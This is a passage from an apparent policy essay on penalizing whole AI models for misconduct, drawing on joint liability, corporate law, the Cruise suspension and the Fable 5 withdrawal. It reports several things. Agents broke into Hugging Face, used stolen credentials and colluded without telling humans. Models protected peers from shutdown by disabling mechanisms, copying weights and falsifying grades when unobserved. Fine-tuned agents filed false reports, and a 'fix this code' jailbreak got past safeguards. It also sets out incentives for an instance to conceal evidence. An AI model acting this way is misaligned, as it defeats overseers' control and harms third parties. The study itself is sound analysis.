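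News of an actual penalty had a larger effect than a description of the rules. With the neutral wording and the small fine, telling Grok and Gemini that another company had been fined raised Grok's compliance from 8% to 92% and Gemini's from 12% to 80%. News that someone had escaped an audit lowered compliance in some models, though the drop was statistically significant in only two. These agents learned from a peer's punishment that they should obey, the opposite of the lesson people feared from OpenAI's deactivation of its prototype. However, they could avoid the fine by complying, which wouldn't protect an agent that expects other instances to bring on a ban.

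An immediate demand could easily outweigh a possible fine. When an employee mentioned an urgent deadline, again with the neutral wording and the small fine, no model complied with the law more than 9% of the time. Adding an instruction to obey all laws whatever the user asked restored full compliance only in Qwen 3.5 Flash. Similar pressures could also outweigh a ban that might come weeks after a task.

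### Punishing copies in a repeated game

An agent might ignore a warning but change its behavior after a penalty. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) used a repeated game, in which agents could react to a penalty in later rounds. The game resembled Chapkovski's contribution game with students, but had groups of four, ten rounds and a return of 0.4 tokens to every player for each token contributed. In one version, players could pay one token after the contributions to take three from another player.

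All four players were copies of the same Qwen 2.5 model, which was tested in six sizes from 0.5 billion to 32 billion weights. The chance to punish one another lowered the copies' contributions in the final round at every size, by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens, whereas it raises people's contributions by about 12 tokens.

Teo found more generally that the models hardly adjusted to what happened during a game. People usually contribute less each round as they become disappointed with one another, but the models' contributions stayed level or rose. Agents that adjust so little are unlikely to learn from a penalty.

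This working draft tested only one older family of models, and more capable ones may behave differently. Teo's software sometimes failed to read how much punishment a player had chosen and recorded it as zero, so the true amount may have been higher. The players' fines did not threaten any model with withdrawal.

The copies also often punished the wrong players. At three of the six model sizes, players who contributed more tended to receive more punishment, which gave them a reason to contribute less. Only the largest model clearly aimed its punishment at players who contributed little.

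## Can instances of one model police one another?

The players in Teo's game could see what the others had contributed and punish them for it. Most instances of a commercial model can do neither. One instance may be helping a customer change a flight while another, in a different company's software, defrauds someone of his savings. Under a whole-model penalty, the first instance would be penalized for the second's offense, much as a borrower is held liable for her partner, but it would have far less chance than the borrower of preventing the offense.

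### How instances differ from borrowers

Joint liability works best when members choose one another, but instances of a model don't choose which other instances run. A new instance starts when a user opens a chat or a program requests a task. An instance working at an airline's help desk would have good reason to refuse liability for copies that practice breaking into computers, just as safe borrowers in Ghatak's work on group lending refuse risky partners, but no instance can refuse. Only the developer can sort them, by deciding which deployments to allow.

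Members must also be able to observe one another. An instance normally sees only its own instructions and conversation and whatever its tools can reach, so it can't tell whether another instance has done something wrong, let alone whether the cause was bad faith, a mistake or a deceitful user. The developer could show it other conversations, but those belong to other customers, who may not want them shared.

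Punishing a fellow instance is even harder. A woman who defaulted on a Green Bank loan still had to live among her neighbors. But an instance usually carries no reputation from one task to the next, and its task may end before any other instance learns of the offense.

The last condition is that members value what they stand to lose. Experiments on shutdown do not settle whether an instance cares what other instances can do after its own task ends.

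Teams of agents on one platform are more like a lending group. Many companies are starting to use several agents on one job, sometimes with one agent assessing another's work (Kahn, 2026, *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*). Such agents can read one another's files and messages, and their deployer can let them reject or report another agent's work. The agents in OpenAI's July test built a team of this kind without permission, so the records of the Hugging Face attack are unusually good evidence of how copies react when they see one another misbehave.

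### What the agents did about one another in July

Most agents joined in, and they stood to gain from it. Wijk and colleagues used an AI model to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. The model labeled 97 as wanting access to the scorer or information about it, and 21 as wanting to help the other agents. An agent could have several motives, and the investigators had no time to check the labels carefully. Still, a borrower's default costs her partners money, whereas a successful break-in would have given every agent on the board useful information, so the agents had little reason to stop one another.

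Some agents treated the others' conduct as justification. One acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, then reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

The investigators found that one agent refused to take part after recognizing another agent's uploads as malicious. A second decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen credentials. A third, which had come across someone's email credentials, considered writing to the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. It asked for consent on the message board, where another agent vetoed the idea as social engineering (tricking a person into giving access), and the third agent complied. The agent that objected had apparently found the first way into Hugging Face. It opposed deceiving a researcher but advised getting the data from Hugging Face directly.

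The agents could restrain one another through rules they had developed for announcing a hold, vetoing a plan and naming one agent as the owner of a task. One agent that wanted to replace an unresponsive teammate's file announced a countdown and went ahead only when no one objected. But the agents mostly used these rules to coordinate their cheating, which fits Heckathorn's point that a cohesive group can enforce defiance as well as obedience.

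The agents also needed a way to identify one another before they could hold the right one to a rule. Unlike neighbors, copies of a model can't recognize one another on sight, and anybody could post under any name. On 13 July, one agent accidentally impersonated another and triggered an unwanted action, and some agents then began signing their messages with cryptographic keys. At least 19 agents published keys, and they sent 429 signed messages by the end of that day. At least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

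None of the agents told a human. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered it. One decided that reporting exposed credentials wasn't its task. Others saw no way to reach anybody, though they didn't look for one. Some took their concerns to the message board instead, treating it as the authority. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, the early warnings came from an internal team, which noticed an agent using a message board about a month before a security monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. The staff on call decided the test could continue.

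The incident is evidence of what copies do when misconduct helps them all and reporting it brings no benefit. The agents' silence doesn't prove that joint liability would fail, because nobody had told them that they would all be penalized for one another's misconduct, and OpenAI had not set them up to watch one another.

It also offers a little evidence on whether instances value a shared future. Many agents risked failing their own exercises to run experiments that could help only the others. Some passed on what they had learned as their own runs were ending, and one that set up an automatic signal for the others noted that it would not be around to see the result. An agent that wanted only to pass its own test would not have done these things. But one researcher told the investigators that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, so this may have been a trained habit.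 The agents were also helping others that were running at the time, which is different from caring whether the model is still available next year.

### Giving agents a way to report one another

Agents can misuse a reporting channel against rivals. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, studied this in three simulated settings. In one, agents advertised products on social media and competed for the votes of simulated users. In another, chatbots competed to give the answer that users preferred. In the third, fishing companies shared a lake whose fish stock could collapse if they caught too much. Each setting had written rules, such as a ban on deceptive product claims. Any agent could report another, and an agent that the system removed earned nothing more.

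Each game lasted 15 rounds. Half the agents were well behaved and half were misaligned, but all were built on the same Qwen model. Ye and Steinhardt produced some of the misaligned agents by fine-tuning the model on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the games. They produced others through instructions alone, which ranged from winning at all costs to explicit directions to use reports as a weapon. The agents misaligned by instructions had the same weights as the well-behaved agents and differed only in their instructions.

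The simplest rule removed any agent that another agent reported. In the advertising and chatbot games, the fine-tuned agents filed many false reports, and the rule removed well-behaved agents nearly as fast as rule-breakers. Nobody had trained or told the fine-tuned agents to file false reports. Some of them wrote in their reasoning that reports were a way to eliminate competitors.

In the fishing game, the same kind of agent mostly told the truth. An advertiser gains by removing any competitor, honest or not, but a fishing company gains most by removing the one that takes too many fish. Lenders try to create the same incentive when they make borrowers liable for each other's debts. This incentive was not enough to keep agents honest when they were told to win at all costs, and their false reports removed most of the companies within three rounds.

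A whole-model penalty creates only part of this interest. Each instance would lose from another's offense, as the fishing companies lost from overfishing. But removing the culprit saved the remaining fish, whereas reporting an instance to a developer that bans the whole model doesn't protect the other instances.

Ye and Steinhardt tried four ways to make reports more reliable. In the first, a small AI model checked each report before any agent was removed. This filtered out many false reports, but an agent could file another without penalty. The second also removed any agent whose report failed the check, which punished an honest mistake as harshly as a lie.

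The third gave each agent a reputation of (2 + *v*)/(3 + *v* + *f*), where *v* is the number of its reports that the checker had confirmed and *f* the number it had rejected. The checker examines an accused agent only when the reputations of the agents reporting it add up to at least 2/3. A new agent starts at 2/3, so its report alone is enough, but a known liar's report counts only if other agents also report the accused. An agent can cheat this system by mixing true reports with false ones. An agent with ten confirmed reports and ten rejected ones still has a reputation of 12/23, or 0.52, so reports from two such agents trigger a check.

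The fourth made each false report count for more than the one before. If the first counts as 3, the second as 6 and the third as 9, ten false reports add up to 165. The same agent's reputation then falls to 12/178, or about 0.07, and it takes ten reports of that weight to trigger a check.

The table compares the five rules for fine-tuned agents. A score of 1 means a rule was no better at telling rule-breakers from compliant agents than removing agents at random, and higher scores are better.

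| Rule | Advertising | Chatbots | Fishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove anyone reported | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 |
| Check the report first | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 |
| Check, and remove false reporters | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 |
| Weigh reports by reputation | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 |
| Weigh by reputation, with growing penalties | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 |

No rule was best in every case. Removing false reporters did worse than chance with the fine-tuned chatbots, but scored 6.83 with chatbots explicitly ordered to abuse the system, because those chatbots gave themselves away so often. Reputation with growing penalties scored only 1.83 in that case, but it came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of game and misaligned agent, so it is the safer choice when the kind of agent is unknown.

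These scores measure which agents the rules removed. They don't show whether the threat of removal made the remaining agents behave better, so they are better evidence about identifying offenders than about deterring them. The rules also penalized one agent at a time. If anything, the experiments support using peer reports, with the evidence checked, to target a limited penalty.

### When models protect other models

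Ye and Steinhardt's agents competed with one another. In other experiments without this rivalry, models took steps to keep one another running. Kahn describes a study of this behavior, which researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz, led by the computer scientist Dawn Song, call peer preservation. They gave a model a routine job at a fictional company, such as grading another model's work or managing the server that held that model's weights. The model could learn from the files it read that doing the job faithfully would get the other model shut down, but nobody asked it to prevent the shutdown.

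All seven models in the study sometimes protected another model from shutdown by inflating grades, disabling the shutdown mechanism or copying the other model's weights to a different server. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the mechanism in 99.7% of trials when the two models had worked well together, and Gemini 3 Pro copied the weights in up to 97%. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused openly, saying that its peer deserved an appeal first. Models also protected peers they had worked badly with, though less often.

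The researchers don't know why. A Google DeepMind study had found that instructions stressing the importance of finishing the job explained much of the earlier evidence that models protect themselves, but Song told Kahn that the instructions in this experiment did not stress it. Fortune (2026) quotes the researchers as suggesting a general aversion to harming other agents, "or perhaps something resembling AI solidarity". The models may also have been role-playing. The scenarios were artificial, and a model that shields an AI colleague might do the same for a human one. So the study is better evidence that models sometimes act as if they cared about a peer's survival than that they feel loyal to their own copies.

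If instances do have such a concern, a shared penalty could deter them directly, as Lanni thinks it did Athenian fathers. An instance might also try to talk another out of an offense that would endanger them all.

But once the offense has happened, the same concern gives a witness a reason to keep quiet. Suppose the developer has a 50% chance of discovering an offense without a report, and bans the whole model whenever it learns of one. A witness that values the model's survival at 100 expects to lose 50 if it says nothing and 100 if it reports. If it can cut the chance of discovery to 20% by hiding evidence, it expects to lose only 20. A witness that cares more about the other instances gains more by covering up.

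Song's team saw this kind of concealment in some models, which graded a peer accurately when they believed people were watching but falsified the grade or rescued its weights when they believed nobody was. Most models also protected themselves more when a peer was present. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 31% of trials with a peer present, compared with 1% when alone.

An English tithing could escape its fine by bringing the suspect to court. A developer could similarly promise that an offense reported by a fellow instance will bring only a scoped penalty. A witness that thought the promise 90% reliable would expect to lose 10 by reporting and 50 by keeping quiet, so it would report. But the developer would then give up the whole-model penalty whenever the policing worked.

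### Why a copy may miss the offense

An instance that is willing to report misconduct still has to recognize it, and copies tend to share one another's judgment. If training has taught a model that some shortcut is acceptable, an instance that sees a copy take it may see nothing wrong. Adding more copies doesn't help much. Five reviewers who each miss a fifth of all offenses would together miss about one in 3,000 if their errors were independent, but one in five if they were copies that all missed the same offenses.

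The July investigation provides some evidence of this. Wijk and colleagues relied on fresh instances of GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, and Sol often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. They worry that its summaries were too charitable as a result, and think a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of its errors. Shared weights can't be the whole explanation, though, since most of the transcripts came from the prototype. A reviewer may start to adopt an agent's point of view after reading millions of words of its reasoning, whatever the reviewer's weights are.

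Instances of one model may still be able to police one another, because an offender's judgment depends on its situation as well as its weights. Many of the agents in July had worked for a long time on an exercise with no legitimate solution, surrounded by others who were cheating and urging them to help. A fresh instance, given only the transcript and an instruction to look for misconduct, is under none of that pressure. Sol found many of the falsified records and attempts to evade security checks that the investigators later described, and better instructions improved its work somewhat. Similarly, Ye and Steinhardt's instructed agents had identical weights but used the reporting system very differently when their instructions differed.

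Whether the reply holds depends on what caused the offense. A fresh copy may recognize the offense immediately if the cause was an impossible task or the influence of other misbehaving agents, but if the cause was training, the fresh copy starts with the same fault. What happened in July may have involved both kinds of cause. OpenAI measured much better behavior under ChatGPT's usual software and instructions, which suggests that the situation mattered. But Axios reports that in one training run OpenAI had inadvertently rewarded agents for exploiting their surroundings when their proper tools didn't work. Even a fresh copy of a model trained this way might regard such a workaround as ordinary problem-solving.

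A developer can guard against shared blind spots by having a different model review the transcripts. Whichever model it uses, the developer doesn't need to threaten the reviewer. Lenders make borrowers liable for one another partly because borrowers don't work for the bank and need a reason to watch each other. A developer can start an instance, give it the transcripts and tell it to report what it finds. If the reviewer is a copy of the offender and cares about the model's other instances, the threat of losing the whole model would only give it a reason to overlook the offense.

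## Does suspending a model discipline its developer?

The strongest argument for penalizing a whole model is that lost revenue hurts the company best able to prevent the next offense. A suspension would cut off money the developer earns from the model, and the developer can change every instance that starts afterwards by retraining the model or restricting what its agents may do. This argument doesn't depend on instances watching one another or caring about the model's future.

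In the earlier example, a million instances each misbehave with a probability of one in 100,000, each offense has an even chance of being detected, and the model is suspended after the first detected offense. The chance of a suspension is over 99%, but it falls to 5% if the developer's training reduces the rate of misconduct to one in ten million. If a suspension would cost $100 million in revenue, the improvement is worth about $94 million to the developer.

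### Why employers pay for their employees' torts

The law has long applied this reasoning to employers. Under vicarious liability, one party is legally responsible for the acts of another whom it can control. If a delivery driver carelessly injures someone while making deliveries, the victim can sue the driver's employer for damages, even if the employer trained and supervised the driver properly.

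In *On Collective Punishment* (2006), a pair of blog posts by the economist Gary Becker and the judge Richard Posner, Posner treats an employer's liability for its employees' accidents as an efficient form of collective punishment. A driver who causes an accident at work usually can't afford the damages, so the employer pays them. The employer has a right to recover the money from the driver, but that right is rarely worth much for the same reason. The employer also knows more than the government about how its employees work, and if it expects to pay for accidents, it will use that knowledge to prevent them. Levinson's account of collective penalties rests on the same idea. Posner adds that an employer might replace some fallible workers with robots.

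An AI instance can't pay damages either, and its developer has more control over it than most employers have over their staff. The developer can retrain all instances of a model at once and read a written record of each one's reasoning, which no employer can do with its workers.

Becker agrees about employers but thinks collective punishment is a mistake when the people punished can't prevent the act. The host of a large party, for example, can't count every guest's drinks. A bar could stop serving customers after four drinks, but heavy drinkers would move on to the next bar. He argues that parents should answer for young children, but less so as the children grow up and the parents lose control of them.

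By this standard, a developer that runs a model on its own servers is a good target for a penalty. A developer that has published the weights has little more control over the model than parents have over an adult child. Some offenses depend mainly on the deployer, which may have given an agent permissions it didn't need. Like Becker's drinkers, a user who wants help with a crime can try another company's model.

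Posner calls collective punishment "highly exceptional" because it punishes so many people for one person's act. He would reserve it for cases where individual punishment is inadequate and either the group penalty is mild or the harm to be prevented is very great. An employer's liability is also much narrower than the suspension of a model. When a driver causes harm, the employer pays for the victim's loss, and its other drivers keep working.

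### A penalty that depends on revenue

*Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) starts from the standard rule that a company's penalty should equal the harm divided by the chance of detection. If an offense does $1 million of harm and the authorities detect one in four, the penalty should be $4 million. The company then expects to pay $1 million per offense, so it has a reason to prevent any offense it can prevent for less. The price of its product will also reflect the harm the product does.

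The cost of a suspension depends on what the model earns, not on how much harm it did. Thirty days offline costs a developer $300 million if the model earns $10 million a day, but only $300,000 if it earns $10,000 a day. OpenAI's prototype had no customers, so deactivating it cost OpenAI no sales. Suspending GPT-5.6 Sol would have cost far more, although Sol accounted for only a small share of the attackers.

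The loss doesn't depend on fault either. A careful developer loses as much as a careless one with the same sales. A large company may be able to move customers to another of its models, while a start-up with only one model might go out of business.

The threat of suspension also gives a developer little reason to make partial improvements. In the example with a million instances, halving the misconduct rate would reduce the chance of a suspension only from 99% to 92%, which would save the developer about $7.5 million on average. A fine of $20 million for each detected offense would cost the same $100 million on average at the original rate, but halving that rate would save $50 million. The threat of suspension mainly rewards a developer that can make offenses very rare.

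Fines have a weakness too, since a company can't pay more than it has. If an offense could do more harm than the developer could ever pay for, taking the model offline may be safer, though it would prevent harm through incapacitation rather than deterrence.

### The same model under a new name

A developer may also be able to avoid most of the loss by renaming the model. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) examines how penalties for price-fixing companies might apply to AI agents. It points out that the developer of a sanctioned "Model A" might change 1% of the model's parameters and release "Model A.1" with a clean record. Copying and altering a model costs almost nothing, and there is no agreed standard for when an altered model becomes a new one.

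If the developer in the earlier example can release a successor within a week, a 90-day suspension costs it at most $70 million instead of $900 million. It might lose even less if customers are willing to wait.

A rule about how much of the model must change wouldn't solve this problem, because changing a few weights might repair the fault and long retraining might not. A regulator should want to allow a repaired successor and block one that has only been renamed, and it can tell them apart only by testing how they behave. The tests would have to reproduce the conditions of the original offense, because a model's behavior can differ greatly between deployments.

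The regulator could instead impose the penalty on the developer. Idowu and colleagues mention that the World Bank barred the construction company Colas Madagascar from its projects for two years over collusion and fraud. A company can't escape this kind of ban by renaming its product. But a ban on an AI developer would take all its models offline, including those that had nothing to do with the offense.

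### When looking for misconduct makes the penalty worse

A harsh penalty can also make a company less willing to investigate its own misconduct. *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (Arlen, 1994) first made this argument, and Arlen and Kraakman develop it with the example of a securities firm that considers recording its brokers' phone calls. The recordings would deter some fraud but also give the government evidence of the fraud that still occurred. Under strict liability, the firm pays for every offense the government detects, however careful it has been.

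In their numerical example, employees commit five offenses if the firm doesn't monitor them, and the government detects each with a probability of one in five. Monitoring reduces offenses to three but raises the chance of detection to one in two. The firm therefore expects to pay one fine if it doesn't monitor and one and a half if it does, and raising the fine widens this gap.

Arlen and Kraakman's solution is to set a high penalty and reduce it for firms that monitor their employees, investigate suspected offenses and report what they find. These firms would still pay a penalty equal to the harm divided by the chance of detection. The table applies this to their example, assuming that each offense does $2 million of harm and monitoring costs $1 million.

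| | Firm doesn't monitor | Firm monitors |
|---|---|---|
| Offenses | 5 | 3 |
| Chance of detecting each offense | 20% | 50% |
| Expected cost if every firm pays $4 million per detected offense | $4 million | $7 million |
| Expected cost if every firm pays $10 million | $10 million | $16 million |
| Expected cost if firms that monitor pay $4 million and others pay $10 million | $10 million | $7 million |

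Monitoring costs $1 million and prevents $4 million of harm, so it benefits society under every rule, but only the last rule makes it worthwhile for the firm.

A suspension that follows the first detected offense creates the same problem. With these detection rates, monitoring would raise the chance of at least one detection from 67% to 88%. A developer that expected to lose its whole model after any report would have reason to keep fewer records, read fewer transcripts and turn away outside investigators. OpenAI might not have let Wijk and colleagues investigate if a single bad finding could have led to a ban on Sol.

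The argument applies only to measures that make detection more likely. The threat of suspension can still encourage safer training and stricter isolation of tests, which prevent offenses without producing evidence against the developer. The argument also matters less when outsiders will discover the offense anyway, but much of the important information about a model's conduct is in records that only the developer holds.

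Competition authorities already offer large discounts on fines to companies that report cartels. Idowu and colleagues describe how MAN, a member of a European cartel of truck makers, avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing the cartel. Each member of a cartel has to worry that another will confess first. A developer that alone knows what its model did doesn't have this worry, so a discount would have to outweigh the good chance that nobody will ever find out.

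Reducing fines for companies that report their own misconduct can lead them to do more harm, according to *Profitable Misconduct, Corporate Governance, and Law Enforcement* (Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer, 2025). The paper models companies that profit from misconduct even after fines. Suppose a minor version of an offense earns a company $6 million and brings an expected fine of $4 million, while a more serious version earns $12 million and brings an expected fine of $14 million. The company prefers the minor version, which leaves it $2 million ahead. If the government halves the fines for companies that report themselves, the minor version nets $4 million and the serious one $5 million, so the company chooses the serious one.

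This is a good objection to very generous discounts. Admati and colleagues note that federal prosecutors in New York have introduced a policy under which companies that report their own fraud can avoid prosecution and fines entirely, even if the press has already exposed it. The objection is weaker against Arlen and Kraakman's proposal, which would still make the company pay for the harm. For AI developers, the two arguments together suggest a lower penalty for those who report, but one still large enough to make the misconduct unprofitable.

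### When contestants and managers share the fine

The size of the penalty also matters when a regulator shifts part of it from one party to another. Wu and Bayer (2025) studied this in *Does joint liability reduce cheating in contests with agency problems?*. Their motivating example was sport, where a coach may encourage an athlete to take drugs but only the athlete is punished if the drug use is discovered.

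In their game, two teams compete for a prize of 90 tokens. Each team has a contestant and a manager. The contestant chooses how much effort to make and receives two-thirds of the team's winnings, while the manager makes no effort and receives the other third. Both say whether they want to cheat, and a computer picks one answer at random. Cheating doubles the effect of the contestant's effort, and an audit catches a cheating team a quarter of the time. Under individual liability, the contestant pays the whole fine. Under joint liability, the manager pays a third of it.

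Cheating should gain a team an extra sixth of the prize, or 15 tokens, of which the manager gets 5. If the fine is 65 tokens, cheating costs the team 16.25 on average and the manager 5.42, so he does better not to cheat. If the fine is 55, his share is only 4.58, so he still gains by cheating. The contestant is now more willing to cheat because she pays only part of the fine.

In theory, then, sharing the fine can reduce cheating only if the expected fine is more than a sixth of the prize. Below that level, sharing the fine may increase cheating. This threshold assumes that cheating doubles the effect of effort. More generally, if cheating multiplies that effect by δ (delta), the threshold is (δ − 1)/(2(1 + δ)) of the prize.

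Wu and Bayer tested the predictions with 248 people at the University of Adelaide, who played 20 rounds each. They later added two groups with a fine of only 40 tokens, to give joint liability the best chance of backfiring. The table gives the share of decisions in favor of cheating, with the predictions in parentheses.

| Fine | Individual liability | Joint liability |
|---|---|---|
| 65 tokens | 61.0% (50%) | 53.0% (25%) |
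| 55 tokens | 62.4% (50%) | 62.1% (75%) |
| 40 tokens | 58.2% (50%) | 63.2% (100%) |

Sharing the high fine reduced cheating, but by much less than the theory predicted. The estimated reduction in the last ten rounds was 11 percentage points, just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.073). Sharing the lower fines made no significant difference, although the theory predicted that it would increase cheating.

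Managers became more honest when they shared the fine, even when their share was too small to matter in theory. They chose cheating more than 80% of the time when they paid nothing, compared with 56% when they shared the high fine and 62% when they shared the 55-token fine. Contestants chose cheating more often when the fine was shared. Their rate rose from 42% to 50% with the high fine and from 45% to 62% with the 55-token fine.

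A developer resembles the manager, since it profits from the work without doing it. But an instance pays no fines, so making the developer liable does not relieve the instance of any liability. The deployer resembles the contestant more closely than the instance does. If a regulator moved liability from deployers to developers, developers would have more reason to train their models well, but deployers might become less careful about the tools and permissions they give the models.

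Real companies can also adjust in ways that Wu and Bayer's players could not. Admati and colleagues show that shareholders who profit from misconduct can cancel out a fine on their managers by insuring them against it or giving them a larger share of the profits.

### What happened to Cruise

No government seems to have suspended an AI model for long enough to show how its developer would respond, but California did suspend a fleet of driverless taxis that ran on one company's software. On 2 October 2023 a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a woman crossing the street and knocked her into the path of a taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. According to KTVU's *Cruise fined $500,000 for filing false report about driverless car dragging pedestrian* (2024), the taxi ran over her and stopped, but didn't detect her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull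 over.

On 24 October California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permits to operate driverless cars. The department's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) lists among its reasons that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. According to the public broadcaster KQED, the department complained that Cruise had failed to disclose full details of the crash. Cruise said it had shown officials the whole video. A law firm that Cruise hired to review the matter later found that staff had tried to play the video over a poor internet connection and had not mentioned the dragging.

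*California suspends Cruise self-driving cars from operating in the state* (Hull and Welch, 2023) reported that the suspension followed a series of high-profile accidents. In August the department had asked Cruise to halve its fleet after a collision with a fire engine. The suspension had no end date, and Cruise could regain its permits only by meeting the department's requirements. But it could still test cars with a safety driver, so it could keep working on its software. Cruise could not have avoided the suspension by renaming that software, because the permits belonged to the company.

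Within days of the suspension, Cruise stopped driverless operations throughout the United States, and in November it recalled 950 cars to install software that would keep them still after a similar collision. The chief executive resigned, and by the end of the year the company had dismissed nine other executives and cut about a quarter of its staff. The recall fits what the argument for whole-model penalties predicts, since the company that controlled the software corrected every car at once. But Cruise also faced federal investigations and bad publicity, so the suspension may not have caused all of these changes.

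Cruise also punished its own executives. Arlen and Kraakman hope companies will do this when they can identify those responsible more easily than the government can. In *Corporate Criminal Liability* (2012), Arlen argues that the state generally needs to penalize individuals as well as the company to deter corporate crime.

The robotaxi business did not recover. In January 2024, the Associated Press reported that the collision had "derailed" General Motors' self-driving ambitions (Liedtke, 2024). General Motors stopped funding the business that December, after spending more than $10 billion, and moved the work into its driver-assistance program. The company cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the service, so the suspension was at most part of the reason.

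The penalty for concealment was tiny by comparison. In November 2024, Cruise agreed to pay $500,000 for giving federal safety regulators a false report on the crash, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Prosecutors deferred the charge under a three-year agreement (Claims Journal, 2024). Courthouse News' *Driverless car company admits to lying about pedestrian crash, but escapes prosecution* reports that officials gave Cruise credit for its prompt internal investigation and its cooperation after the false report.

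A company that could lose its whole fleet over a crash but only $500,000 for lying about it has a strong reason to lie. There is no proof that Cruise reasoned this way, and hiding the facts hurt it, because misrepresentation was one of the grounds for its suspension. Other companies might conclude that they should disclose everything. But California also suspended Cruise because its cars were unsafe, so it is unclear whether an honest report would have saved its permits. Arlen and Kraakman's remedy requires the authority to make clear in advance how the penalty will differ for companies that report honestly.

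### Who can order a model off the market

The European Union has the broadest legal power over whole models. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act against providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. It can require a provider to comply with the Act, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the EU. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

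These powers avoid some of the problems with a simple ban. The Commission can fine a provider without taking its model away from customers, and it must consider the gravity and duration of the offense in setting the amount. Its guidelines count a provider's further training of a model as part of that model's lifecycle, which makes it harder to escape an order by releasing a "Model A.1". The Act requires providers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents, but it sets no fixed reduction in fines for those that do.

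The Commission does not appear to have used these powers so far to withdraw a model or fine a provider. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority used an older power to order OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks. The company restored the service after adding privacy notices and an age check. The dispute was about how OpenAI handled personal data, which it could change without retraining the model.

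American authorities have less formal power. California requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents and can fine them up to $1 million per violation, but the law doesn't provide for withdrawing a model. The federal AI Kill Switch Act is still a proposal, though informal pressure led Anthropic to pull back Claude Fable 5.

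## What does suspending a model cost people who did nothing wrong?

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and withdrew it from all customers worldwide three days later. It returned on 1 July, after about 18 days. The withdrawal followed a government order prompted by a weakness in Fable's safeguards, which a person could exploit to get help that Fable was supposed to refuse. Nobody accused an instance of acting on its own, but the episode is still good evidence of how a whole-model penalty harms customers, because they lose the same access whatever the reason for the order.

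### Why everyone lost access to Fable 5

Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Anthropic gave Fable strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks and offered it to the public. Mythos has fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners for finding and repairing software flaws. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested Fable and found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards.

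The jailbreak was simple. *'Fix this code'* (Kahn, 2026) describes it using an account by Katie Moussouris, a security specialist whom Anthropic had asked to review Amazon's report. Fable refused when the researchers asked it to review some code for security issues, but it produced patches when they asked it to "fix this code". A model has to find a flaw before it can patch it, so an attacker might use the same request to look for weaknesses.

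Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else, and then told the Treasury secretary. The next day the administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the jailbreak or withdraw its models. A formal export-control order arrived just after 5 p.m., with criminal and civil penalties for disobeying it. Both models were offline by 10 p.m. A lawyer at the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground" because it relied on powers that weren't designed for publicly accessible AI systems.

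The order barred foreign nationals, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic, from using either model without the government's approval. CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that the order did not require a general shutdown. But according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Mythos's selected partners also lost access, even though Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards, not Mythos's.

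The government's stated reason was broader than the jailbreak. Freifeld reports for Reuters that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited an unacceptable risk of the models reaching military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern. Fortune (2026) reports that White House officials described the controls as a last resort. David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, said the administration had first asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or remove the model. "Dario refused," Sacks wrote, according to IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide*.

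Anthropic denied that the jailbreak was serious enough to justify this. In its own tests, less capable models such as GPT-5.5 found the same flaws. Amazon's report included one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw, and all eight models Anthropic tried could reproduce it, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Moussouris thought any attempt to remove the behavior would only make Fable worse at defending software. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls.

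Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion and had picked Moussouris as its reviewer. But the signatories included people from other companies, among them its competitor Google. Anthropic also says the government's letter gave no details of the danger. The public evidence suggests that the jailbreak offered attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere, but officials may have had other good reasons to worry. Herrera and Nolan cite reports in the *Washington Post* that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency controls before Fable's release, and that the administration suspected a South Korean company with access to Mythos of having ties to China.

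Anthropic then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. The company says the classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases and passes the blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The government let some American organizations use Mythos again from 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable returned the next day. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the situation between the company and the administration as a fragile truce.

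### What Fable's users lost

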